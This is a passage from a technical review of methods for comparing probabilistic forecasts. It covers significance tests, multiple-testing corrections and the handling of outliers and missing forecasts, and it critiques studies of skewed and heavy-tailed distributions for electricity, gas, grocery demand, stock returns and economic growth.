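When the score is the log score, the sum of the differences is a log-likelihood ratio. The Vuong test, from *Likelihood ratio tests for model selection and non-nested hypotheses* (1989), uses this ratio to check whether two models are equally close to the truth. Amisano and Giacomini (2005), in *Comparing Density Forecasts via Weighted Likelihood Ratio Tests*, extend it to time series and out-of-sample forecasts, and let the user weight part of the distribution more heavily. However, Holzmann and Klar point out that this weighting makes the log score improper, for the reason given in the previous section. The censored likelihood score can replace the weighted log score in the test.

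The simple Vuong test, which compares the ratio with a Normal distribution, is only for non-nested models. Wilson (2015), in *The misuse of the Vuong test for non-nested models*, shows that the test fails when researchers use it to test for extra zeros. He simulated 100,000 samples of 100 Poisson counts and fitted a Poisson and a zero-inflated Poisson to each. The statistic was almost never negative, and its distribution was far from Normal. This happens because the Poisson lies at the edge of the zero-inflated model, where the probability of an extra zero is zero.

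The same problem arises in sample with the Normal and Student's t, since Student's t approaches the Normal as its degrees of freedom go to infinity. The Johnson SU and the skew-t overlap, because neither contains the other but both approach the Normal. Newer tests handle overlapping models without first testing for overlap. Liao and Shi (2020) propose one in *A nondegenerate Vuong test and post selection confidence intervals for semi/nonparametric models*. For out-of-sample comparisons, Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, add a small random disturbance to the numerator and denominator of the Diebold-Mariano statistic.

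### Choosing the family on the test data

Suppose a forecaster tries ten skewed families on the test data and then tests only the best one against the Normal. If none of the ten is really better than the Normal and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes a 5% test is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%. In practice the results are correlated, which lowers the chance, but it remains well above 5%.

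The simplest remedy is to choose one family on the validation data and test it once on the test data. If the test data were also used to make that choice, the test has to account for all the families tried. *Comparing Density Forecast Models* (Bao, Lee and Saltoğlu, 2007) does this with a "reality check", which tests whether the best of many candidates beats a benchmark by more than chance would produce when that many are tried.

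Hansen, Lunde and Nason's model confidence set compares all the candidates without a benchmark. The procedure first tests whether they have the same expected score. If the test rejects equality, the procedure removes the worst candidate and repeats the test on the rest until it no longer rejects. In large samples, a 90% set contains the best candidate with a probability of about 90% or more. If the Normal and four skewed families all remain, the data are not informative enough to choose among them, and the forecaster can pick the simplest.

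Testing repeatedly as new data arrive causes a similar problem. A forecaster who runs a 5% test at five equally spaced times, and stops as soon as it is significant, has a 14% chance of a false positive. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) constructs confidence intervals that remain valid however often the user looks at them. It applies them to forecasts that the website FiveThirtyEight and Las Vegas bookmakers made for 25,165 baseball games. It also uses e-processes, which measure the accumulated evidence against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, an e-process has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the forecaster can stop and reject the hypothesis as soon as it does. These methods usually need more data than a single test on a date fixed in advance.

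### Many series and correlated hours

A day's 24 hours form 276 pairs. If a forecaster tests the score difference for the price spread of every pair at the 5% level and no model is truly better, about 14 tests will be significant on average. The spreads all come from the same 24 prices, so false positives tend to occur together, and their number might vary from none in one test period to fifty in another.

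The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. Here each p-value has to be below 0.05/276 = 0.00018, which requires a one-sided test statistic of at least about 3.57. Holm's method is never less powerful than Bonferroni's. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/276, the next with 0.05/275 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that is not below its threshold. Both methods limit the chance of even one false positive to 5%, whatever the dependence between the tests.

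A forecaster who can accept a few false positives can instead control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the significant results. The Benjamini-Hochberg method sorts the p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most 0.05 × k/276, and treats the k smallest as significant. For k = 40, the threshold is about 0.0072. The basic method is valid for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence, but not for every kind of dependence.

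Often the question is only whether one model is better overall. To test this, one can average the 24 hourly score differences for each day and run one test on the 383 daily averages, still allowing for correlation between days. Treating all 9,192 hourly differences as independent is a serious mistake, because differences from the same day tend to move together. If the differences for any two hours of a day have a correlation of 0.5, the true standard error is 3.5 times the one that assumes independence, and a 5% test gives a false positive 58% of the time.

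### Days with missing forecasts

Suppose the skewed model fails to converge on 10 of the 383 days. On the other 373, its log score is better than the Normal model's by 0.06 on average. On the 10 failed days, which happen to be volatile, the forecaster must issue a crude fallback that scores worse than the Normal by 3. Over all 383 days, the skewed model is then worse by 0.02 on average, but dropping the failed days would make it appear better.

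The comparison should therefore include the fallback forecasts. If an archive of old forecasts has gaps and no record of a fallback, the forecaster can fill the gaps with a simple rule that uses only information available at the time, and report how much the result depends on that rule. The forecaster can safely drop a day whose outcome is missing for reasons unrelated to the price or the forecasts, such as a random data error. Even then, the autocorrelation calculation should use the calendar dates, so that Monday and Wednesday remain two days apart when Tuesday is dropped.

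### One extreme day

In the earlier example of an outcome six standard deviations from the mean, Student's t had a better log score than the Normal by 10.9. Suppose the Normal is better by 0.02 on average over the other 382 days. The t then leads by an average of 0.0085 per day over all 383 days, so the ranking depends on whether the test period includes that one day.

The Diebold-Mariano test gives some protection against an extreme day, because such a day also raises the standard error. Suppose instead that the t leads by an average of 0.03 a day over the 382 days, and that the daily score differences have a standard deviation of 0.3. The test statistic is then 1.95. Adding the extreme day almost doubles the average lead to 0.058, but the statistic falls to 1.81. The test is not valid with very heavy tails, because it requires the score differences to have finite variance. The Normal's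 log score contains the squared error, so its variance is infinite if outcomes follow a t distribution with 4 or fewer degrees of freedom.

Electricity prices can be this extreme. Hirsch and Ziel report 154,597 five-minute intraday price changes for the first seven months of 2020, with a standard deviation of €8.13. The largest fall and largest rise, both over €2,100, account for about 92% of the sum of squares. Without those two values, the standard deviation would be about €2.40, close to the €2.15 recorded for 2019.

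A plot of the running total of d_t shows whether a lead built up steadily or came from one jump. The forecaster can also repeat the test without the few days that have the largest differences, but only as a check, because those days may be the reason for using a heavy-tailed family. The CRPS is less sensitive to such days, because the difference in CRPS between two forecasts F and G can't exceed 2∫|F(x) − G(x)| dx, however extreme the outcome. When the size of the score differences changes over time, the modified tests in *Tests for equal forecast accuracy under heteroskedasticity* (Harvey, Leybourne and Zu, 2024) can detect a difference in accuracy more often than the original test.

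### Significant but tiny differences

With enough data, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. Suppose the skewed model lowers the average CRPS from €3.00 to €2.99 over 1,100 independent days, and the daily differences have a standard deviation of €0.15. The test statistic is 2.2, which is significant at the 5% level, but the 95% interval for the improvement runs from €0.001 to €0.019. If the skewed model is harder to maintain or sometimes fails, an improvement of at most two cents may not justify using it.

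As the previous section showed, two forecasts with similar CRPS can differ greatly in the tails, so a company that sets reserves by an extreme quantile should test the difference in pinball loss at that quantile. A battery owner can test the daily differences in the trading income that each forecast would have produced in the same way.

A non-significant result does not prove that the models are equally good. In the example with correlated days, the interval for the log score difference runs from −0.022 to 0.142. At the lower end, the skewed model's density at the outcomes is on geometric average about 2% lower than the Normal's, and at the upper end it is about 15% higher. If the true difference is 0.06, a one-sided 5% test needs about 620 independent days to have an 80% chance of detecting it, or about 1,150 days if the correlation is 0.3.

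## Comparisons on electricity prices

Four studies test skewed or heavy-tailed forecasts of electricity prices on days outside the estimation sample. Two of them, one by Abramova and Bunn and the other by Hirsch and Ziel, appeared in earlier examples. The third, by Ciarreta and colleagues, covers Spanish prices. The fourth, *Distributional neural networks for electricity price forecasting* (Marcjasz, Narajewski and colleagues, 2022), uses neural networks to produce the distribution parameters.

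A four-parameter family had the best overall results in all four studies, but only three of them gave the Normal the same explanatory variables as the other distributions.

| Study | Target | Test days | Normal rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abramova and Bunn | 276 German day-ahead price spreads | 383 | Same candidate variables for μ and σ |
| Hirsch and Ziel | German intraday prices, in five-minute steps | 1,256 | No explanatory variables |
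| Ciarreta and colleagues | Spanish day-ahead prices | About 1,100 | Same candidate variables for μ and σ |
| Marcjasz and colleagues | German day-ahead prices | 554 | Same kind of network and inputs |

### German price spreads

Abramova and Bunn forecast the difference between every pair of hourly prices in the German day-ahead auction, taking the earlier hour minus the later one. Their data run from January 2012 to March 2017, and the test days begin in mid-March 2016. Each equation starts with eight explanatory variables: the previous day's spread, the gas price, the coal price, the differences between the two hours in wind, solar and demand, a marker for weekends and holidays, and an interaction between the demand difference and the level of demand. They repeatedly delete the least significant variable and refit until every remaining coefficient is significant at the 5% level. Doing this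 for every spread and every test day took 216 hours on eight processor cores.

The choice of family depended on whether the models included these variables. Without them, AIC favored ST5 for 74 spreads, ST1 for 68, the Johnson SU for 49 and SEP2 for 14. With them, ST5 had the lowest pinball loss on the validation data for 123 spreads, SEP2 for 45 and the Johnson SU for 22. ST5 beat the runner-up by an average of 4.8% where it came first, compared with an average lead of 1.4% where another family did. Abramova and Bunn therefore consider ST5 a robust choice for anyone who wants a single family for all spreads.

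For the final test, they compared the family chosen for each spread with a Normal model that went through the same variable selection. The skewed forecast had the lower average pinball loss on 258 spreads and the Normal forecast on 18. They chose the families on earlier data, so the test needs no correction for the number of families tried.

The skewed family won some of its 258 spreads by default. For 13 spreads, the Normal model produced no forecast on more than 200 of the 383 days, and Abramova and Bunn counted the skewed family as the winner. The skewed model failed that often for four spreads, and Abramova and Bunn do not explain how they counted them. One spread is in both groups, so 16 spreads did not allow a proper comparison. The skewed family won at least 242 of the other 260, so its lead does not depend on the defaults. But a Normal regression that fails this often suggests a problem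 with the algorithm or the variables, not with the Normal shape. Smaller steps or fewer variables might have fixed it.

The skewed model also failed to produce forecasts on between 1 and 70 days for another 46 spreads. Abramova and Bunn averaged its losses over the remaining days, so these failures did not raise its average loss. On days when the extreme quantiles failed, they dropped the outermost one or two on each side and scored the rest, which leaves out part of the tails.

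The spread between hours 2 and 3 was especially difficult because a third of its values were zero. Five of the six families did not converge on the training data. The sixth, the Johnson SU, then failed on more than 200 test days, and so did the Normal. As explained earlier, ties can make the likelihood of a heavy-tailed family unbounded, which may explain why the skewed families failed but cannot explain why the Normal did. A two-part model would suit this spread better than either the Normal or a skewed family.

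The Diebold-Mariano tests gave these results:

| Result of the one-sided test | Spreads |
|---|---|
| Skewed forecast better at the 5% level | 161 |
| Better at the 10% level only | 15 |
| Not significant at the 10% level | 48 |
| No result, because a skewed forecast was missing | 49 |
| Total | 273 |

This total omits three of the 276 spreads, all with ST1 as their chosen family. Abramova and Bunn chose ST1 for 33 spreads, but only 30 of these appear in the test results. The 49 spreads without a result are also unevenly distributed across families. They include 21 of the spreads for which SEP2 was chosen, almost half, but only 2 of the 123 for which ST5 was chosen.

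The skewed forecast was significantly better at the 5% level on 161 of the 224 spreads with a result (72%). If the forecasts were equally good, we would expect about 11 significant results by chance. Abramova and Bunn describe the 48 non-significant cases as having equal forecasting power. The test cannot show this because it can detect only an advantage of the skewed forecast, so the Normal could have been significantly better on some of the 48.

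Their variable selection may also have put the Normal at a disadvantage. As noted earlier, heavy-tailed errors make the ordinary standard errors for the Normal's σ equation too small. If they are too small by a factor of 1.6, a useless variable appears significant at the 5% level about one time in five, which would leave too many variables in that equation. Robust standard errors, or selection by validation score, would avoid this.

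Abramova and Bunn do not report an average percentage improvement. They describe the skewed forecast as strongly better on 12 spreads and moderately better on 90, with smaller gains on most of the rest. Many of the 258 wins may therefore matter little in practice.

### Intraday prices in five-minute steps

After the day-ahead auction, traders can keep trading German electricity until shortly before delivery. Hirsch and Ziel forecast the price path from 185 to 30 minutes before delivery, in 31 five-minute steps. At each step, a logistic regression gives the probability of at least one trade. If the simulation produces a trade, it draws the price change from a Johnson SU or skew-t distribution. Otherwise, the change is zero. The share of intervals without trades fell from 18% in 2016 to 2% in 2019, so the point mass at zero mattered less in later years.

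They refit the model for each delivery hour on a rolling window of 365 days and simulate 1,000 paths per forecast. Their CRPS is the average pinball loss over 99 quantiles, so it is about half the usual CRPS. The energy score evaluates the whole path.

| Model | CRPS | Energy score | Coverage of 50% interval | Coverage of 99% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-part Johnson SU | 1.218 | 17.13 | 62.8% | 99.1% |
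| Past paths drawn at random | 1.222 | 17.27 | 49.1% | 98.4% |
| Joint Student's t for all 31 changes | 1.240 | 17.50 | 62.2% | 98.6% |
| Joint Normal for all 31 changes | 1.275 | 18.01 | 68.0% | 97.2% |
| Random walk, Student's t with zero mass | 1.304 | 18.17 | 72.6% | 99.6% |
| Random walk, Student's t | 1.323 | 18.39 | 74.8% | 99.6% |
| Random walk, Normal | 1.472 | 20.03 | 82.4% | 98.9% |
| Two-part skew-t | 1.748 | 28.25 | 60.4% | 98.9% |

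Only the two-part Johnson SU and the two-part skew-t use explanatory variables such as forecast wind output. Hirsch and Ziel did not fit a Normal with the same variables, so the results do not show how much the Johnson SU's shape contributed to its success.

The simpler models allow a fairer comparison of distribution shapes. Replacing the Normal with Student's t lowers the CRPS by 2.7% in the joint model and by 10% in the random walk. Adding a zero mass to the random walk lowers the CRPS by another 1.4%. Part of the 10% reduction comes from a single delivery hour, hour 6, when the Normal random walk had extremely large errors.

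The Johnson SU beat past paths drawn at random by only 0.3% on the CRPS and 0.8% on the energy score. The difference in energy score was statistically significant. Hirsch and Ziel added up the scores for the 24 hours of each day to avoid treating the hours as independent, and they allowed for autocorrelation. The random past paths had slightly smaller errors for the mean and median, and their 50% interval was much better calibrated. The Johnson SU's 50% interval was too wide, although its 99% interval was almost exactly right.

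The skew-t did badly because of hour 6. On 11 March 2020, this hour had five-minute price changes of more than €2,000, and the skew-t forecasts remained poor afterwards. If the skew-t matched the Johnson SU in the other 23 hours, its average CRPS in hour 6 must have been about €12.70 higher than the Johnson SU's. If this difference arose entirely after 11 March, it averaged about €110 per day over that period. The root mean square error over all hours was €110 for the skew-t and €6.57 for the Johnson SU.

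Hirsch and Ziel conclude that the Johnson SU is more robust to outliers. But their evidence is one episode in one delivery hour, and the skew-t's problem there may be due as much to its parameterization as to the family. In this version of the skew-t, σ is the standard deviation, which can become extremely large relative to the width of the distribution's center as τ approaches 2. A cap on sudden increases in σ, like the one in the fallback rule described earlier, might have limited the problem.

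The estimated skewness was close to zero for all hours. The Johnson SU's success in this market is therefore evidence for heavy tails and a changing scale, but not for skewness.

Some of the reported interval scores are doubtful. The Winkler score of a 99% interval is its width plus 200 times the distance by which the price falls outside it. The 99% intervals of an ARIMA benchmark missed 15.5% of prices, yet their average score was only 13.7. Even if the intervals had no width, the missed prices would have to lie less than €0.45 outside them on average, which is hard to believe when the model's median forecasts were wrong by €3.30 on average.

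### Spanish prices from 2020 to 2024

Ciarreta and colleagues study a much more turbulent period. The average Spanish day-ahead price rose from €34 in 2020 to €168 in 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and fell to €63 in 2024. They fit a separate model for each hour on a rolling window of 730 days and forecast prices for the last three years. The explanatory variables include forecasts of wind output, solar output and demand, prices from the past week, the previous day's highest and lowest prices, and markers for weekdays, months and events such as the pandemic lockdown. They use a LASSO penalty to select among these variables.

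All the models have equations for location and scale. The Johnson SU comes in three versions: one with constant shape, one in which only the asymmetry parameter varies, and one in which all four parameters vary. The sinh-arcsinh distribution (SHASH) has constant shape. The table gives the mean absolute error of the point forecast and the pinball losses, averaged over the 24 hours. The fourth column is a recalculation, explained below.

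| Measure | Normal | Johnson SU, constant shape | Same, without one forecast | Johnson SU, all four varying | SHASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 19.44 | 21.89 | 19.46 | 19.39 | 19.34 |
| 1% pinball loss | 1.87 | 3.53 | 1.18 | 1.13 | 1.24 |
| 5% pinball loss | 3.92 | 5.95 | 3.64 | 3.53 | 3.86 |
| 95% pinball loss | 3.41 | 3.85 | 3.72 | 3.41 | 4.01 |
| 99% pinball loss | 1.55 | 1.38 | 1.35 | 1.29 | 1.42 |

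The Johnson SU with all four parameters varying had a 40% lower loss than the Normal at the 1% level and a 17% lower loss at the 99% level. At the 95% level the two had equal losses, and their point forecasts were almost equally accurate. The version with constant shape parameters did worse than the Normal on every measure except the 99% loss. Ciarreta and colleagues conclude that letting all four parameters vary is important.

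However, a single forecast seems to cause most of the constant-shape version's poor results. In hour 3, its mean absolute error was €71.04, compared with about €12.80 for the other two Johnson SU versions. Ciarreta and colleagues give the uncertainty of this average as 58.23, almost exactly the size of the excess. When one day dominates an average, the standard error roughly equals that day's contribution. Multiplying 58.23 by 1,097 days gives an error of about €64,000 per MWh for that day. The pinball losses also fit this explanation. They rise by about 56 at the 1% level but only 0.6 at the 99% level, as they would if the whole forecast distribution were far too high.

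The version with varying asymmetry failed similarly in hour 8, where one forecast was about €7,200 too low by the same calculation. A simple check against the market's price limits would have caught both forecasts.

The fourth column of the table excludes the contribution of the €64,000 error. Using the Normal's forecast for that day instead would give almost the same figures. With the error excluded, the constant-shape Johnson SU's loss is 37% lower than the Normal's at the 1% level and 13% lower at the 99% level. Most of the improvement in the far tails therefore comes from using the Johnson SU family. Letting the shape vary helps mainly at the 95% level, where the constant-shape version's loss is still 9% higher than the Normal's.

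The Normal's high loss at the 1% level means prices fell below its 1% quantile too often. In hour 11, for example, its average loss was €3.40. If the price had never fallen below the quantile, the quantile would have had to be €340 below the price on average to produce that loss, far more than is plausible. The fully varying Johnson SU did better than the Normal at this level in 22 of the 24 hours.

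The improvement in the upper tail was much less widespread. At the 99% level, hours 20 to 22 accounted for 97% of the fully varying Johnson SU's total advantage. The Normal did better in 10 of the 24 hours at the 99% level and in 13 at the 95% level. The more flexible model did not improve predictions of high midday prices.

The significance tests are less reliable than they look. Ciarreta and colleagues do not correct for autocorrelation. They also pool the 24 hours, and their standard errors suggest that they treat the roughly 26,000 hourly losses as independent. For example, the standard error of the Normal's mean absolute error averages 0.55 for a single hour and is 0.12 for all hours together, close to 0.55 divided by the square root of 24, as expected if the hours were independent.

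A small correlation between hours would change some results. SHASH had a slightly lower mean absolute error than the Normal, with a p-value of 0.017, but the p-value would be about 0.19 if the score differences for any two hours of a day had a correlation of 0.1. The fully varying Johnson SU's advantage at the 1% level is more secure. Even with perfectly correlated hours and the least favorable correlation between the two models' losses, its advantage would be about 2.7 standard errors, before allowing for correlation between days. At the 99% level, its advantage would be only 0.9 standard errors in the same worst case.

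The €64,000 error also affects the tests. When one day accounts for nearly all of the difference between two models, the Diebold-Mariano statistic is close to 1 however large the error is, and the p-value is about 0.32. At the 1% level, the constant-shape Johnson SU had three times the loss of the fully varying version, yet the p-value was 0.31. This high p-value does not mean that the two models are equally good on ordinary days, or that the failure is unimportant.

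Ciarreta and colleagues also choose their preferred model by its results on the test days, without a separate validation period. They report only four quantiles in the tails, with no CRPS, log score or interval coverage, so the quality of the rest of the distribution is unknown.

### Neural networks with Normal and Johnson SU outputs

Marcjasz and colleagues come closest to changing only the distribution family. They train two kinds of neural network on German day-ahead prices. One produces a mean and a standard deviation for each of the next day's 24 prices, or 48 numbers. The other produces four Johnson SU parameters for each price, or 96 numbers. Both have two hidden layers and can use the same inputs: past prices, forecasts of demand and renewable output, fuel and carbon prices, and the day of the week. They train both networks by minimizing the log score, retrain them every day on the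 latest 1,456 days, and evaluate them from late June 2019 to the end of 2020.

An automated search chose the inputs, layer sizes and other settings by trying 2,048 combinations on data from 2015 to 2018. Marcjasz and colleagues ran the search four times for each family and got very different networks. For example, one Johnson SU network had 565 neurons in its first hidden layer and 962 in its second, while another had 940 and 58. The best settings from different searches scored within 2% of each other before the test, but their CRPS on the test days differed by up to 10%.

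That is more than the difference between the two families, so comparing one Normal network with one Johnson SU network could have been misleading. Marcjasz and colleagues therefore combine the four networks for each family in two ways. The first averages the probabilities, which produces a mixture of the four distributions. The second averages the quantiles, so the combined 10% quantile is the mean of the four 10% quantiles.

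Suppose that two networks forecast a price with Normal distributions, one with mean €20 and the other with mean €40, both with a standard deviation of €5. Averaging the probabilities gives a distribution with two peaks and a standard deviation of €11.20. Averaging the quantiles gives a Normal with mean €30 and a standard deviation of €5. Averaging the quantiles of Normal distributions always gives another Normal, while averaging their probabilities can produce skewness and heavy tails. The forecasts with averaged quantiles are therefore better for comparing the Normal and skewed shapes.

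The CRPS in the next table is again an average pinball loss. The last two columns show how many of the 24 hours of the day passed the Kupiec test, which checks whether an interval's coverage differs significantly from its nominal level. With 554 days, a 90% interval passes if it covers between about 87.5% and 92.5% of prices.

| Forecast | CRPS | Mean absolute error | Root mean square error | Hours passing, 50% interval | Hours passing, 90% interval |
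|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, averaged probabilities | 1.351 | 3.663 | 5.962 | 2 | 6 |
| Normal, averaged quantiles | 1.348 | 3.670 | 5.962 | 13 | 20 |
| Johnson SU, averaged probabilities | 1.304 | 3.542 | 6.146 | 1 | 4 |
| Johnson SU, averaged quantiles | 1.299 | 3.564 | 6.174 | 14 | 13 |

With averaged quantiles, the Johnson SU had a 3.6% lower CRPS than the Normal. It was significantly better than every other forecast in the study in a Diebold-Mariano test on daily totals. Its median forecasts had a 2.9% lower mean absolute error than the Normal's, but its mean forecasts had a 3.6% higher root mean square error. The mean forecasts were probably worse because fitting a Normal by likelihood estimates the mean directly, whereas the mean of a Johnson SU also depends on its estimated tails.

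The Normal was better calibrated at the 90% level, where 20 hours passed the test, compared with 13 for the Johnson SU. However, a forecast can pass this test and still be poor. With a naive forecast based on the price one day or one week earlier, 23 hours passed, but the CRPS was 3.585.

The method of averaging had almost no effect on the CRPS but a large effect on coverage. With averaged probabilities, the Normal's 90% interval passed in only 6 hours instead of 20.

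The test period ended before the energy crisis of 2022, and the score covers only the quantiles from 1% to 99%, so the results give little evidence of how either family would perform on extreme prices. The Johnson SU network is still a common benchmark, and *Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage* (2026) uses a version of it.

### What the four studies agree on

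Flexible families improved tail forecasts more than overall accuracy. The Johnson SU networks lowered the CRPS by 3.6%, while the Johnson SU lowered the 1% pinball loss for Spanish prices by 40%. These figures come from different markets and periods, but they are consistent with the earlier calculation, in which a Normal forecast of heavy-tailed data was slightly worse on the CRPS and much worse at extreme quantiles. The improvement did not extend to every quantile, as the 95% level in Spain shows.

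None of the studies gives a strong reason to choose a skewed family over the Normal for forecasting only the mean. The Johnson SU networks had a higher root mean square error, the point forecasts of Spanish prices were almost equally accurate, and past paths drawn at random had the smallest errors in the intraday market.

In the three GAMLSS studies, the flexible models produced missing forecasts, months of poor forecasts after one extreme day, or price forecasts far outside the legal limits. The networks did not fail in these ways, but their accuracy varied a lot from one search to the next. These problems could easily cancel out an improvement of a few percent, so checks and fallback forecasts matter as much as the choice of family.

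The best family differs between studies. ST5 did better than the Johnson SU on most German spreads, whereas the Johnson SU did far better than a different skew-t in the intraday market. The studies also do not show whether the improvement comes from asymmetry or from heavy tails, because none of them fitted a symmetric Student's t with the same explanatory variables. The intraday results suggest that heavy tails can matter even when skewness is close to zero. Student's t is therefore worth including among the candidates for electricity prices, since it also has one parameter fewer to estimate than these skewed families.

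## Comparisons on gas prices, demand, stock returns and economic growth

It is unclear from the electricity studies how much of the improvement came from a changing spread and how much from skewness or heavy tails. Some studies of other targets change one feature of the model at a time, which makes these effects easier to separate.

### Gas prices

Berrisch and Ziel (2022), in *Distributional modeling and forecasting of natural gas prices*, forecast two daily prices at the Dutch trading hub TTF, one for delivery the next day and one for delivery throughout the next month. Their data run from January 2011 to March 2020. The first fit uses 1,012 days. The estimation sample then grows over a test period of 1,056 days for the day-ahead price and 1,079 days for the month-ahead price.

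Their models have skew-t errors (the SST version) and a spread that depends on the previous day's spread and forecast error. Models of this kind are called GARCH models. For the day-ahead price, with e as the previous day's error in euros, the estimates are

σ_today = 0.025 + 0.726 σ_yesterday + 0.291|e| if e ≥ 0

σ_today = 0.025 + 0.726 σ_yesterday + 0.190|e| if e < 0

On Mondays the result is 34% higher, because news builds up over the weekend. If σ was €0.50 and the price was €2 above the forecast, the next day's σ is €0.97, compared with €0.77 if the price was €2 below it.

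The best competing model is a vector autoregression (VAR), which predicts the gas price from recent changes in gas and oil prices and has a constant spread.

| Model | CRPS, day-ahead | CRPS, month-ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.2834 | 0.2126 |
| Full model with constant spread | 0.3053 | 0.2205 |
| Full model without the rollover term | not applicable | 0.2276 |
| VAR, Student's t errors | 0.3252 | 0.2356 |
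| VAR, Normal errors | 0.3386 | 0.2336 |

The full model's CRPS is 13% lower than that of the best VAR for the day-ahead price and 9% lower for the month-ahead price. Berrisch and Ziel attribute these gains mainly to the model's volatility equation and heavy tails. For the day-ahead price, the volatility equation accounts for about half of the gain. With a constant spread, the model would still have beaten the VAR by 6% because of its better equation for the mean. Heavy tails are a less convincing explanation, because the best VAR also had t-distributed errors.

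For the month-ahead price, the mean equation contributes most to the full model's lead over the VAR. On the first trading day of each month, the contract moves to the next delivery month, so the previous day's price refers to a different product. The full model instead uses the previous price of the two-month-ahead contract. Without this correction, the lead over the VAR shrinks from 9% to less than 3%, and the full model's root mean square error rises from 0.400 to 0.462, the same as the VAR's.

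Replacing Normal errors with t errors lowered the VAR's CRPS by 4% for the day-ahead price but raised it by 0.9% for the month-ahead price. Berrisch and Ziel did not report their full model with Normal errors, which would have been the most useful comparison. Its CRPS would probably have been only slightly worse than with t errors. A t distribution fitted to the raw day-ahead price changes has only 2.3 degrees of freedom, but the errors of the full model have 6.4, so the changing spread accounted for much of the apparent tail weight. By the earlier calculation, using a Normal forecast with the right spread raises the CRPS by only 0.9% even when the errors have 4 degrees of freedom.

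Skewness mattered even less. The estimated skewness for the day-ahead price did not differ significantly from zero. The month-ahead errors were significantly but only mildly skewed to the right, with 56% of the probability above the peak.

The reported gains are probably overstated, because Berrisch and Ziel kept only the components that lowered the CRPS on the test days. The data also end before the European gas crisis of 2021 and 2022.

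### Grocery demand

A shop that sells fresh food must choose how much to stock each day, and the cost of a mistake depends on whether it stocks too much or too little. Suppose each unsold unit costs h and each unit of unmet demand costs b. The cheapest stock level is then the quantile of demand at level b/(b + h). *Distributional regression for demand forecasting in e-grocery* (Ulrich, Jahnke and colleagues, 2018) studies a German online retailer that aims to meet demand on 97% of days. If h is €1, this target implies that b is about €32. The total cost is then 33.3 times the pinball loss at the 97% level, so any change in forecasts that reduces the loss reduces the cost by the same percentage.

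Ulrich and colleagues forecast daily demand for tomatoes, carrots, grapes, mushrooms and minced meat at six warehouses. They refit each model every month on the previous twelve months of data and test the forecasts from September 2016 to August 2017. The explanatory variables include price, past demand and the orders already placed for that day. The website records what customers want before showing them what is out of stock, so the data measure demand, not just sales.

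The benchmark is an ordinary linear regression with Normal errors and a constant spread. The alternatives include GAMLSS models with Normal, gamma, Poisson and negative binomial distributions. For every product, a GAMLSS model had the lowest cost, up to 25% below the benchmark's, but no distribution family was best for all five products. The Poisson model did badly because its variance must equal its mean. For grapes, it was among four models whose service levels fell below the target by up to 17 percentage points.

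The 25% reflects several changes, since the GAMLSS models also allow curved effects and a changing spread. To see how the effects of spread and shape can compare, suppose demand for grapes on Mondays follows a gamma distribution with mean 200 and standard deviation 60, and the standard deviation on the other five delivery days is 30. A regression with a constant spread would use a standard deviation of about 37 every day.

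| Forecast for Monday | Stock for a 97% target | Actual service level |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, constant spread | 269 | 87% |
| Normal, correct spread for Monday | 313 | 95.6% |
| Gamma, correct spread for Monday | 327 | 97% |

Correcting the spread adds 44 units, and correcting the shape adds 14. The shape still matters because a shortage costs 32 times as much as a surplus, but a forecaster who changed only the distribution family would leave the larger error uncorrected.

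Ulrich and colleagues compared the families on the test days, so the saving from using the best family for each product is partly luck. The comparison is also noisy, because demand at one warehouse should exceed the 97% quantile on only nine of about 300 test days. Quantile regression and quantile forests, which don't assume a distribution family, also performed well.

### Stock returns

Share returns allow the cleanest comparison, because Holzmann and Klar use the same equation for the spread in every model and change only the distribution of the errors. In their GARCH model,

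σ_t² = ω + α(y_{t−1} − μ)² + βσ²_{t−1}

where y is the daily return. The errors are Normal, Student's t or skew-t. The data cover the S&P 500 index and Deutsche Bank shares from 2009 to 2016. With a rolling window of 500 days, this leaves 1,505 forecasts for the index and 1,525 for the bank.

The table gives Diebold-Mariano statistics. A positive number favors the second model in the column heading, and values beyond ±1.96 are significant at the 5% level. The rows for large losses and gains use the censored likelihood score.

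| Series and score | Normal vs. t | Normal vs. skew-t | t vs. skew-t |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, CRPS | 1.26 | 1.78 | 1.22 |
| S&P 500, log score | 3.31 | 3.53 | 1.38 |
| S&P 500, losses over 1% | 2.61 | 2.91 | 2.04 |
| S&P 500, gains over 1% | −1.77 | 0.63 | 2.79 |
| Deutsche Bank, CRPS | 1.10 | 0.84 | −0.54 |
| Deutsche Bank, log score | 2.30 | 2.10 | −0.39 |
| Deutsche Bank, losses over 1% | 1.67 | 1.96 | 2.38 |
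| Deutsche Bank, gains over 1% | 1.76 | 1.19 | −1.33 |

Heavy tails significantly improved the log score for both series, even though the Normal model already had a changing spread. The difference did not show up in the CRPS, as expected, because the CRPS is not very sensitive to a distribution's shape.

The value of skewness depended on the region. For the index, the symmetric t did well on losses but slightly worse than the Normal on large gains. The skew-t, which can have a heavier tail on one side, beat the t in both tails. For Deutsche Bank, the skew-t's advantage on large losses is significant. Holzmann and Klar call the t clearly superior for the bank's gains, but none of their statistics for that comparison reaches 1.96. They also report several scores for each of four regions, so a few significant results could be due to chance.

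They do not give the average scores, but the fitted distribution allows a rough estimate of the gain. For Deutsche Bank, the t has 8.4 degrees of freedom. If returns follow this distribution, the expected log score of a Normal forecast with the correct variance is only 0.014 higher than the t's, so its density at the outcome is about 1.4% lower on geometric average. However, the loss exceeded once in a thousand days is 25% larger under the t than under the Normal.

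### Economic growth and the Normal explanation

Forecasters of economic growth have argued about skewness more than anyone else. The debate concerns growth at risk, the 5% quantile of the forecast distribution. Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone (2016), in *Vulnerable Growth*, estimate it for the United States with quarterly data from 1973 to 2015. Their explanatory variables are current growth and an index of 105 financial measures that rises when financial conditions tighten. They work in two steps:

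1. Separate regressions predict the 5%, 25%, 75% and 95% quantiles of growth over the next one or four quarters.
2. For each quarter, they choose the four parameters of a skew-t (the ST2 version) to match those four quantiles.

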